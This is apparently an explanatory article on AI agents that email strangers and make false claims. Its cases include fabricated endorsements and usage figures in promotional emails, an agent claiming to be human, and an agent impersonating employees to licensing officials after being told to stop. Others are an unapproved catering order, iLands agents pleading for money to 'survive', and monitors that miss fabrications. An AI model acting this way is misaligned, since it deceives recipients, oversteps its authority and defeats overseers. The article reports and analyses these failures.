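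In the puzzle-game campaign, the agents made false claims without starting from a misunderstanding. Their emails about the game were mostly accurate at first but became less so after five to ten messages. Sonnet 4.5, however, claimed from the start to have followed a gaming channel called Wanderbots "for years", although it had joined the Village only on 30 September, according to AI Digest. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations nationwide had deployed the game, perhaps because it had been emailing so many of them. Opus claimed that many teachers were using it as a warm-up exercise. Sonnet 3.7 made up usage figures and testimonials from fictional teachers.

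Sonnet 3.7's written reasoning about those figures consists of a plan to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This suggests that the model was imitating other promotional emails. Such emails usually contain user numbers and a satisfied customer, and a model that has learned from many of them will tend to produce both, even when it has neither. The best reason to suspect deliberate deception is that the errors consistently favoured the product, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have made the game sound worse. Imitation would also explain that pattern.

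The agents also exaggerated when there was no outsider to persuade. Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at Mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles, and Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots without running any tests. This suggests a general habit of overstating success more than a plan to mislead charities. The habit is still hard to excuse, because a person who filled in a grant application this way would be in serious trouble, even though such forms usually have a box for results.

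Writers on AI disagree about how to describe falsehoods like these. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's Misinformation Review, attributes them to systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* questions whether models lack that understanding, because researchers who look inside a model while it is making something up find activity associated with deception. The post still doesn't call the result a lie, because a model that invents a name is offering its best guess, while knowing that the guess is probably wrong.

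That defence works poorly for the Heifer emails. Opus had a better answer, since the refusal was in its notes. It could also have left the sentence out, because nobody had asked it what Heifer thought.

Sage later looked for direct evidence of intent in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, where an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. Those cases involved fake web addresses and actions the agents had never taken. Tekofsky found no such statement behind the promotional emails. This is only weak evidence that the false claims in them were unintentional, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its output, and Sage searched summaries of that reasoning.

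"Fabrication" is therefore a safer word than "lie" for what the agents wrote, because it covers any false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause. The distinction matters to someone trying to fix the model, but much less to a charity deciding whether to trust a tool because Heifer supposedly uses it.

### Why the emails do not rank the models

Besides the Claude agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent seven promotional emails. GPT-5's emails also misrepresented Heifer's position and contained invented endorsements. Gemini's were all accurate, and Tekofsky half-seriously names it the most honest agent in the Village so far. The third non-Claude agent in her comparison, o3, sent no promotional emails. She guesses that it would not have been very truthful, because it told convenient falsehoods elsewhere, such as claiming to have a phone.

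The samples are far too small to support a ranking. The four Claude agents attempted about 75 emails each on average, and in the puzzle-game campaign most of them started making false claims only after five to ten. Someone who had stopped reading after the seventh email might have thought some of them honest too. Even an agent that put a false claim in a third of its emails would have about a 6% chance of sending seven in a row without one. The real chance is probably higher, because that calculation treats each email as independent, and an agent's claims tend to carry over from one email to the next.

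Gemini's low total of seven emails was also partly an accident. Its mail program froze on the day the charity campaign began, and Gemini spent much of the rest of the week trying to get back in. Gemini had told the other agents to email charities, so its low total is not a sign of restraint about contacting strangers. On other subjects, it was not especially accurate, and it regularly blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks.

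The agents differed in their accumulated notes as well as their models. Sonnet 3.7 had been in the Village since the spring, and Haiku 4.5 arrived on 22 October, less than a week before the emails started. A fresh copy of either model might have behaved differently, especially if Sonnet 4.5 had read Heifer's reply correctly.

Although the samples are small, GPT-5's emails show that Claude models were not the only ones to make false claims, and Gemini's show that an agent can write a promotional email without making anything up.

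### Gaskell and the Manchester event

Much less public information exists about Gaskell, an agent outside the Village that promoted a technology meetup in Manchester in March 2026. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and used a model from Anthropic. It emailed a reporter at Semafor and identified itself as an AI agent.

The reporter tested Gaskell by asking for the first 100 digits of pi. Gaskell supplied them, though anyone with a search engine could have done the same. Gaskell had been honest about being a machine, but its offer of an "exclusive" was misleading. The reporter asked whether it had offered the same exclusive to anyone else, and it had. An exclusive is a promise that no other outlet is getting the story, so the offer was false as soon as a second reporter received it.

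When the reporter asked who else it had contacted, Gaskell refused to answer, saying its media list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell handed over the names of other reporters and parts of its correspondence with them. Those reporters presumably did not know that their replies might be shared with a competitor.

The material also showed that a second agent on the project had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. This suggests that somebody was supposed to approve spending, but nothing stopped the agent from ordering first.

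It is unclear how much the people behind the project decided. Semafor describes a team of seven agents with three human overseers. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes the meetup of 1 April as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell" and mentions neither the overseers nor the other six agents. The evening's main attraction was its AI organiser, and the programme included a live question-and-answer session with Gaskell, so whoever wrote the website had good reason to play down any human help.

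Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old Manchester Metropolitan University student behind the project, told Semafor that he was still experimenting. He complained that the agents could not take in enough text at once and did not distinguish between public and private conversations. These limitations may explain the leaked correspondence, but not who decided to approach the press.

Without seeing Gaskell's instructions, people outside the project cannot tell whether its emails were unrequested contact. If an overseer told it to find press coverage, then a person ordered the emails, and the agent was responsible only for details such as the repeated "exclusive". If the overseers told it only to organise a successful meetup, then Gaskell itself decided to write to reporters, much as the Village agents had decided to write to charities.

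## The shopkeeping agent that called itself a person and wrote to security

Gaskell told a reporter that it was an AI agent, and the note to Rob Pike carried a similar notice. In the spring of 2025, an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office mistook itself for a human in its messages to people. It promised to deliver orders in a blazer and tie and, without being asked, tried to email the company's security staff. In some retellings, the agent pesters security guards, but the shop's email tool could not send real email.

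### The shop and its tools

Anthropic ran the shop for about a month with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad on which customers paid. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account published in June 2025, the shopkeeper was the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a set of tools. Staff called it Claudius.

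According to the system prompt, the agent owned a vending machine, was supposed to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". It also contained a correct description of the agent the whole time: "You are a digital agent". People at Andon Labs could do physical work for an hourly fee, according to the same prompt.

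The agent could search the web, keep notes and change the prices on the iPad. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat program. It also had an email tool for requesting physical help and writing to wholesalers, but the tool worked only inside the experiment. Andon Labs played the wholesalers, and nobody told the agent. Anthropic had also told the agent it was using email when it was really using Slack.

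### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent did not withdraw the claim and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". In further exchanges overnight, it said it had signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. From then on, the agent wrote as if it were human.

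The next morning, the agent told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reproduces a Slack message to an employee named Connor in which the agent describes its outfit and claims to be at the vending machine. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Anthropic writes that the agent was alarmed by the confusion over its identity and "tried to send many emails to Anthropic security".

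The agent then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. There had been no such meeting or joke. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

The agent recovered through another fabrication. People had corrected it about Sarah and about the clothes, but neither correction had ended the episode. The story about the joke let the agent identify as an AI again and gave it an explanation for everything it had written since the previous afternoon. The story was now in its notes too, where the agent could later read it as a record of a real event.

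### What reached real people

The agent sent false messages to real people while it was claiming to be human. An Andon Labs employee read its threat to change suppliers, customers read its promise to deliver in person, and Connor read that somebody in a blazer was standing by the fridge. This wasn't unrequested contact, because the agent was meant to talk to these people and they knew it was an AI.

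Nothing in the agent's task called for the emails to security. The agent decided to write, chose the recipient and composed the text. But Anthropic says only that it "tried to send" them, and the tool could not have delivered them. The Decoder likewise describes the email system as simulated. Some press accounts nevertheless reported that the agent had contacted the company's guards repeatedly. They may have dropped "tried to" from Anthropic's sentence. The Slack message about the outfit makes the mistake easier, because it sounds like something a person would tell a guard.

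So the agent probably didn't email any guards. Security staff may still have heard about the episode, because someone at Andon Labs could have seen the emails and passed them on, or the agent could have found somebody from security on Slack. Anthropic mentions neither possibility. It also doesn't publish the emails or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent was asking for help, reporting an impostor or complaining about its customers.

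The attempt still matters because only the agent's email tool kept the messages from reaching anyone, and the agent had no way of knowing that. With a Gmail account like the Village agents had, it would presumably have sent the same burst of messages to people whose job is to respond to alarms.

### Why it happened

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion and is not entirely sure how the agent recovered. Its report and later remarks by Andon Labs' founders point to a few possible causes, more than one of which could be true.

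One is the length of the run. Going by a chart of the shop's value that begins on 13 March, it had been open for more than two weeks by 31 March. Anthropic treats the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models become when they work with very long texts. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, draws a similar lesson in Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview about the company's experiments. Andon Labs had built a simulated shop as a test before the real one. Backlund recalls that models tended to break down there once their context window (the text a model can take in at once) was very full, and that AI companies were not yet training models for such lengths.

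But Backlund also says that the first real shop ran on almost exactly the same code as the simulation. That code dropped old text as new text came in, so the amount of text in the model's context stayed constant. If the real shop worked the same way, the context was just as full on 30 March, and on most days of the following fortnight, when the agent did not claim to be human. A full context may well have made the agent prone to errors in general, but it does not explain what happened that particular afternoon.

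The setup may also have misled the agent. Anthropic concedes that parts of it were "somewhat deceptive" and that the agent had discovered some of them, such as the use of Slack in place of email. An agent that has found one false statement in its instructions has some reason to doubt the others, including the statement that it is a digital agent. The rest of the prompt also suggested that the agent was human. Nearly everyone who owns a business, works from a home office and signs contracts with suppliers is human, both in life and in the text a model learns from. This would explain the form the agent's errors took. However, the setup was equally misleading on all the other days, so it alone does not explain why the errors happened when they did.

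Anthropic wrote that the agent seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human", and the order of events fits this well. Once the agent's prompt contained its own claim to have spoken to Sarah, it could either take the claim back or add details that supported it. It added a contract signing, which someone had to have attended in person. Delivering snacks and wearing clothes were consistent with being that person. The recovery fits too, since the April Fool's story continued the fiction.

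Something similar happened later in the same experiment, after Anthropic had added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, suggested to Latent Space that after hours of this, the context holds mostly the agents' own words and very little from outside. On 31 March, though, the agent was arguing with a real person who told it that it was wrong. The role-play account therefore works only if those objections prompted the agent to invent more, and it doesn't explain where Sarah came from.

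To help separate these causes, researchers could run the model many times using a saved copy of the agent's prompt from that afternoon and count how often it claimed to be human. They could keep or remove the first mention of Sarah, or describe the email tool accurately. Anthropic reports no such test. Its evidence comes from one run of one model, and it does not claim that other agents will behave the same way.

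### Invented people in other agents

While the agents in the AI Village were organising an event for humans, o3 claimed to have a phone and insisted that the whole team could rely on it to call venues. When Sage later gave the agents fresh memories and asked each to create a personal website, o3 built one about a made-up human named Alex Doe.

Tekofsky suspects that o3 was forgetting that its placeholders were fake. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, for instance, it proposed an invented name and password. That is harmless until the agent condenses its notes and leaves out the word "placeholder". Tekofsky compared the agents and found that o3 invented such data and then forgot it was fake far more often than the other agents did.

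This mechanism could produce an Alex Doe, since Doe is the standard surname for a person whose name is unknown. It explains the phone less well. Tekofsky describes a second habit in o3, which was to assume that things belonged to it. o3 also claimed to own another agent's survey account, and it repeatedly put itself in charge of shared projects. The phone made o3 indispensable to the event, whereas the Shopkeeper gained nothing from Sarah or from Evergreen Terrace. o3's claims also lasted longer than the Shopkeeper's and caused less of a stir. They went mainly to other agents, and none is known to have led o3 to write to a stranger.

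An agent on another of Andon Labs' machines invented four colleagues, and its written reasoning records how. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. On one of them, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team of four roles, and Petersson asked for the members' names. In its reasoning, the model noted that it had no names and that "we need to not fabricate real names". It decided to use generic ones, then presented Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez as the people in charge.

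Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception it saw, an agent made something up to satisfy whoever was asking. The agent's offer to make a delivery in a blazer fits this pattern, since it promised customers better service. Its invention of Sarah fits less well, because nobody had asked for her.

Such inventions are hard to catch automatically. Andon Labs uses other AI models to monitor its agents, but to save money it shows each one only a short window of messages. The company admits that a monitor like this often cannot check whether an agent's claims are true. For example, a message that mentions a chat with Sarah about restocking would look ordinary to a monitor without a staff list.

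### Phase two and the newsroom

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a better shop. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could browse websites, look up customer records and set itself reminders. One of the most effective changes was a rule that it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic added no new defences against the failures of the first phase, and it reports no second identity crisis. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows what caused the first one.

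The agent still proposed messages nobody had suggested. When an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, it asked which items were missing so that it could write to the thieves and demand payment, though it did not know their names. It then offered the employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

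By the summer of 2025, Andon Labs' agents could also draft emails to real organisations, but a person checked them before they were sent. A customer who pretended to have a million dollars asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms. On its own initiative, the agent drafted an email asking for a meeting with an industry programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described the vending business as a company that connected university research with commercial clients. The reviewer rejected the email, so MIT never received it. Andon Labs planned to keep a person overseeing "high-stakes tool calls" until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation.

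In November 2025, Anthropic lent the shopkeeper to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the reporter Joanna Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash the agent said it had left for her. Like the promised delivery, this claim implied that the agent had a body, but this time a person acted on it. The agent was the older version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that it might have broken down because its context window had filled up.

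However, the newsroom is a poor place to study spontaneous confusion, because much of the text in the agent's context was written to deceive it. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent, and one of them persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962.

### Businesses that write to strangers

After the vending machines, Andon Labs gave its agents much more freedom. It gave an office agent called Bengt a phone number, internet access and email without any limits, though Petersson says the staff monitored it closely. Backlund told Latent Space he worries that agents running businesses will send strangers masses of "slop emails". The company has meanwhile opened two businesses where the work includes writing to strangers.

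Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a company quote in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The shop, also called Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and wrote to suppliers about art prints and catering for the opening. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's first two weeks, lists vendors who "ghost me" among the difficulties.

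Luna chose those vendors itself, so in the strict sense many of its messages were unrequested, though Andon Labs must have expected it to contact suppliers to open a shop. A printer or caterer who gets an enquiry from a new shop has little reason to object if the enquiry is honest about who is asking, but Luna's often was not. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*, Luna never began by telling candidates or suppliers that it was an AI, and admitted it only when cornered, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. An employee gave a slightly milder account in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, saying that Luna had mentioned it towards the end of her interview, which she found jarring.

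Mona, the agent at the café in Stockholm, started with a few basic instructions. As Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs summarises them in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona was to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. A café needs permits, electricity and milk, so these instructions implied a good deal of contact with officials and suppliers, but they let Mona decide how and how often to contact them.

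Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that many Swedish services ask for. It attached a sketch of the street outside the café, though it had never seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona also made frequent mistakes in its orders, and then often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the orders.

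The emails about alcohol are the most serious case. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it then did the same under a different colleague's name.

To the official, an email like this looks much like one from an agent that believes it is a person, but the causes are different. Claudius had lost track of what it was, while Mona's reasoning depended on knowing that it was not human. Reminding Mona that it was an AI would have changed nothing, and the direct instruction to stop did not work either. The impersonation also put two employees' names on statements to a public authority that they had not written. This behavior is not limited to Claude models. According to Nextgov's *Meet Mona,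 the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona ran on Google's Gemini before Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, so Gemini probably wrote the emails.

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) extends his call for human review from the Village's emails to any outgoing action that affects other people. He considers the café worse than the thank-you notes, because asking suppliers to undo an agent's mistakes or giving the police a made-up drawing to examine burdens people more than an unwanted email does.

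Andon Labs replies to critics that the café is a controlled environment for finding failures before agents run businesses without oversight, and that it formally employs all the staff, so nobody's livelihood depends on Mona. This arrangement protects the baristas, who at least know whom they work for, but not the licensing officials or wholesalers, who never joined the experiment and have no control over it. Andon Labs already had a remedy in the human review that stopped the email to MIT. A reviewer who read Mona's second letter to the licensing department before it was sent could have caught the problem from the signature alone.

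## Agents that choose their own aims or must earn money

The agents Luna and Mona ran Andon Labs' shop and café, and most of the strangers they wrote to were people a business has to deal with. An agent that wrote to three AI researchers in February 2026 had no task. By that summer, other people were running agents whose only task was to earn money, often to cover the agents' own running costs, and those agents asked strangers for money.

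### An agent with no task

Alexander Yue, who studies physics and computer science at Stanford University, built the February agent as an experiment in 306 lines of code. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, it had web access, a memory that lasted between sessions, and a credit balance that would eventually run out. Yue gave it no task, and his instructions left it to choose its own aims and "who it will become".

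The agent first noticed from its credit balance that it would get only a limited number of sessions. Yue believes it concluded, correctly in his view, that each one had to be meaningful in some way. It read philosophy papers and wrote about the questions they raised. It then found a new paper by Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, on whether AI models can detect that they lack consciousness. The paper covered the same topics the agent had been writing about, and the agent emailed Shevlin. It also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind.

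Yue specified none of the five items in the chair-order example, not even the goal. The Village agents could not score an act of kindness without a human reply, whereas Yue's agent could have kept reading until its credit ran out. This is the clearest case so far of an agent choosing to contact someone. Yue's setup did influence what the agent wrote about, though, because a model that has to decide who it will become is bound to write about itself, and a shrinking balance is an obvious topic.

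Shevlin received the email in late February with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". It began like an ordinary letter about his paper, and the agent didn't identify itself as a Claude Sonnet model with a persistent memory until the second paragraph. He was surprised by how well it engaged with his argument. He replied, but the other two researchers did not.

The agent never read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of an error, according to Yue. For a model to read an incoming email, a program has to fetch the message, put it into a prompt and run the model again. If any of those steps fails, the reply goes unread. Shevlin could not tell from the email he received whether these steps worked, so he spent time on a reply that the agent never read.

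Both sides of this exchange are public, which is unusual. But we have only Yue's account of how the agent went from having a budget to emailing Shevlin. He does not seem to have exaggerated its independence, and he told Fast Company that it may be dangerous to personify agents too much.

### Why the emails turn to consciousness

Other researchers have received similar letters. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes one sent to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper about language models that report subjective experience. The sender called itself "Isabella Cognita" and ran on Claude Opus 5. It told Berg it had "first-person access" to the questions he studied and offered to use that access to help his research.

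Shevlin's explanation for the subject matter is that people tend to talk about consciousness and models learn from what people write. Fiction and philosophy contain many thinking machines that wonder what they are, so a model that has to write as an autonomous AI with a limited time to run has plenty of such text to draw on.

An agent's memory can strengthen this tendency. If it writes about its own nature in one session, it finds the subject in its notes in the next, and it has little else to write about unless someone gives it a task. Something similar may have happened to the two shop agents that chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In Yue's experiment, the notes also determined what the agent searched for, and the search led it to a person who worked on the same subject.

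The choice of recipient matters at least as much. Jeff Sebo, who teaches environmental studies and bioethics at New York University, received about 40 emails from AI agents in a week in September 2026. He told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that nearly all of them began with his research on AI consciousness and welfare, and that most then asked for money in some way. Agents from the same commercial network, iLands, wrote to software founders about software and to a tabletop games site about a *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure. People who write cold emails usually open with the recipient's work, which in Sebo's case includes AI consciousness.

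After Shevlin posted on social media about a letter he had received, other agents that had seen the post emailed him follow-up questions. Researchers who study AI minds are probably also more likely than most people to publish what they receive, so public examples overstate how often agents write about this subject.

Neither Yue nor Shevlin takes the February email as evidence that the agent was conscious. The agent told Shevlin that his work addressed questions it actually faced. In a sense it did face them, since its memory and budget were limited. But a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it experienced anything, so the sentence does not help show whether the agent was conscious.

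Even if models' statements about themselves may carry some weight, as Berg's research allows, there is little reason to prefer unsolicited emails as a source of them. A researcher can run a model many times with a known prompt and see how its answers change with the wording, while the recipient of an email sees one answer and no prompt. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, asks how anyone could separate evidence about a system's condition from evidence about its operator, its instructions or its platform, which no outsider can do for most of these emails.

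### Ten dollars in 24 hours

One of the two agents that wrote to the security writer Bruce Schneier called itself Tenner. It said it was a Claude model and that its operator had given it a rented server, a limited budget for running the model and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75. It had 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

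About twenty hours had passed when the agent wrote. The email, which Schneier published in full, mostly lists what had stopped it. Some sites required captchas, puzzles meant to keep programs out. GitHub refused connections from a data centre, and a discussion site removed a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal would have released any earnings only after two days, well past the deadline. A job market built for AI agents let it in without identification, but the only job it could have finished in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50.

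Email was much easier. The agent set up its own mail server under a hostname from a free service, without buying a domain or supplying a card or phone number. Other mail servers accepted six of its seven outgoing messages. The Village agents had also turned to email when Reddit blocked them and Gmail did not. Agents end up emailing people partly because website operators have spent years developing ways to keep programs out, while inboxes accept messages from almost anyone.

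This explains how the agent reached Schneier, but not why it wrote to him. An instruction to earn money implies some contact with possible customers, and an agent that needs $5.25 within four hours has good reason to contact them. But Tenner asked Schneier for nothing and offered its findings for free. If its account is true, the operator's goal encouraged it to approach buyers, but it chose on its own to write to a security expert. Schneier suspects that models' training text presents him as someone to contact about random security problems, since people contact him about them too.

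The account rests on the agent's word, and the agent is an unreliable source on its operator's instructions because its email gives two versions of the same rule. Tenner first gives the third rule as a ban on claiming to be human when someone sincerely asks. Later in the email, it writes that it declares itself an AI in the first line of everything it posts and that this is "one of my three rules", which is a much stricter requirement.

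The other agent that wrote to Schneier did not mention money. It had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites, and found that eight of the 257 sites with an application form included instructions meant to expose bots. The form on the largest of the eight told bots to ignore the other questions and give the sum of 24 and 24. The agent suggested that Schneier might find this worth a link. It didn't say what its operator had asked for, so it's unclear whether the agent decided on its own to seek publicity.

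Koebler (2026) reports in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that an agent called Kudzu emailed the technology site 404 Media in late August after reading one of the site's articles. It offered itself as a documented case of an agent acting autonomously and said its human creator had told it to earn money. The creator had spent $147.17 on computing, and the agent had earned nothing in six markets. Koebler found the email long and incoherent and could not see why the agent thought he would want to write about it.

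Kudzu and Tenner had both failed to sell their work, and both turned that failure into a story for a writer. This is a fairly natural continuation for a language model, because after hours of failed attempts the agent's prompt is mostly a detailed record of failure, and that record is the one thing it has that other people do not. An agent with a money-making goal may therefore write even to people who have nothing to do with making money.

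### How iLands works

iLands has tens of thousands of agents, whereas Yue, and presumably the people behind Tenner and Kudzu, each ran only one. PawLogic, a startup founded by Kaixin Tang, launched iLands in late July 2026 as a shared economy for AI agents and humans. A user creates an agent in a phone app and gives it a name and a character, such as a dragon healer or a forensic anthropologist. The agent then runs without further prompting. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), it remembers earlier events, takes jobs, hires other agents and keeps its earnings.

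Every action costs the agent tokens, which on iLands are a unit of account for computing costs, not the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a post reproduced by Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Tedium, Tang said that a thousand tokens correspond to roughly one dollar of computing, that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and that agents spent about 230 a day on average. At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would last about two to six weeks.

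An agent that runs out of tokens enters what the company calls Deep Rest. It stops running but keeps its history and possessions, and it can start again if it gets more tokens. When Tang wrote the post, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in this state, or less than 1%. That share may rise, since many agents were new and the company was covering much of the cost.

Agents can also give each other tokens, and some formed a group called Sanctuary that pooled tokens to rescue members that were running out. But these transfers don't reduce the total cost of running the agents. By Tang's figures, 27,000 agents spending 230 tokens a day used about $6,200 worth of computing daily, and that money had to come from PawLogic, the users or people outside the network. PawLogic says it wants people to bring work and payment into the network, so it planned for outside income from the start.

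The iLands agents seem to have earned little money. The profiles of 20 agents featured in October on the company's homepage, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, mentioned five payments with a stated amount, totaling $275. That would have paid for a little over an hour of computing for the 27,000 agents. Other agents may have earned money too, but a company promoting its agents' success would normally feature its best examples.

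Looking for customers still makes economic sense for an agent. At Tang's rate, a single $20 sale buys 20,000 tokens, enough to run an average agent for 87 days. An agent could spend its entire daily budget of about 23 cents on finding customers and break even with one sale every three months. A human freelancer with so few sales would soon give up on cold email. PawLogic also describes how agents turn successful methods into reusable skills, so one paying recipient can make an agent more likely to write to others.

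It is less clear who ends up with the money. Koebler writes that the people who run the agents could in theory profit from them. PawLogic says that the payment stays with the agent. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026), the science writer John Horgan recounts asking Wren, an agent that had offered him a research brief for $30, who would get the money. Wren answered that a human had "awakened" it but neither directed its work nor took any of the income, and that the money would pay for the computing that kept it running.

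Wren presented this as the whole arrangement but left out PawLogic. An iLands agent gets its computing through iLands, so Horgan's $30 would presumably have gone towards a bill that PawLogic would otherwise have to pay at least partly itself.

According to Kgomo's summary of the iLands documentation, agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people, depending on which capabilities and permissions are switched on. iLands also has a programme called First Paycheck for income from outside the network. The company therefore built in the ability to contact strangers, and its token budget gives agents an incentive to use it. As far as outsiders can tell, the agents chose the individual recipients and wrote the messages.

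Jay, the founder of the database tool DB Pro, mentioned in a Hacker News comment that two users had cancelled a competitor's product. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, he describes later receiving emails from two agents on the same day. One was an iLands agent offering competitor research for $20. The other called itself the chief marketing officer of Organ, which it described as a company run by its own agents. It asked why DB Pro was offering a discount if customers liked it so much, and said the email was part of its job. If that is true, its role required it to contact possible customers, and the agent decided only that Jay would be one of them.

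### What the iLands agents sent

The emails offered many different services, but few were useful to the recipients. Agents proposed to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what appears on street-view maps, and to watch exposed surveillance cameras and report what happened. Several offered journalists stories about how little money AI agents were making. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, reports that Valdris, which introduced itself as a game designer, asked for space in a games publication's announcements section to advertise a five-page adventure about a hill of singing mushrooms.

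Some of the emails were competent. Wren told Horgan about a new dispute over a study of whether science is becoming less disruptive, which he had covered in 2023. It summarised both sides and admitted that it had seen only the free parts of two paywalled papers. Horgan already knew about the dispute from one of the scientists involved, and the details matched. The email impressed him, but he did not buy the brief. Jay found no fault with the targeting of the two emails he received, but objected that his comment had invited discussion on Hacker News, not in his inbox.

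Other agents relied on sympathy. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child of about ten or twelve. Yun told the news site Futurism that it had received no orders in 26 days and that its shrinking budget made finding work "a survival mechanic for me". *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026) describes a message from an agent named Manuel, which said it was 18 days old and had sold nothing. Both figures are plausible for agents running on a starting balance. "Survival" is an exaggeration, however, because an agent that runs out of tokens can start again later with its memory intact.

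The company itself uses similar language. Tang described tokens as "basically metabolism" and wrote that agents "earn their own living". According to PawLogic's launch statement, agents lit virtual candles for a "fallen" agent that had run out of tokens. If agents read such terms in their instructions or on the network, that may be where they got the idea that they are fighting for their lives.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, received the most direct appeal. An agent set out its finances and asked him to fund its continued existence because he had thought carefully about the economics of AI welfare. The sender was probably Zack Addy, an iLands agent whose letter Ord made public. iLands mentions this letter in Zack's profile on its homepage and calls Zack the earliest agent in its records with verified earnings in dollars, but does not say who paid. On 2 September, another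 self-described AI agent, Sam Ellis, wrote to Ord as a journalist and asked about agents that approach researchers for funding. Ellis said in the email that a human operator reviewed what it published, but this does not show that a person had approved the email itself.

Four recipients gave counts of the emails they got from iLands agents:

| Recipient | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo | about 40 | the week from 9 September |
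| Ernie Smith | more than a dozen | three days to 11 September |
| Futurism | more than a dozen | six weeks to 15 September |
| 404 Media | about ten different offers | a few days to 15 September |

Adding the single emails that other people have published brings the count to a little over 80. The real total must be far higher. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* that iLands had more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September. If one in a hundred of them had sent a single email, that would be 700 emails. Only the company has the delivery records that could show the actual number.

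The 40 emails Sebo received may have come from agents that each sent him one polite message and moved on. Agents that run on similar models, with similar goals and search results, will often choose the same people to contact, and an agent does not know how many others have already written. Even the Village agents, of which there were only ten, nearly thanked the same programmers twice despite sharing a group chat. If tens of thousands of agents have no common contact list, the best-known researcher on a subject can expect a very large number of emails.

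### How the company answered complaints

Tang apologised to Sebo on X in September. He wrote that iLands had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". He said the company had added an unsubscribe option and was considering limits on how often agents can write, a way to stop contact altogether, and checks to prevent several agents from approaching the same person. 404 Media confirmed that new emails included a link to opt out of messages from either one agent or all iLands agents.

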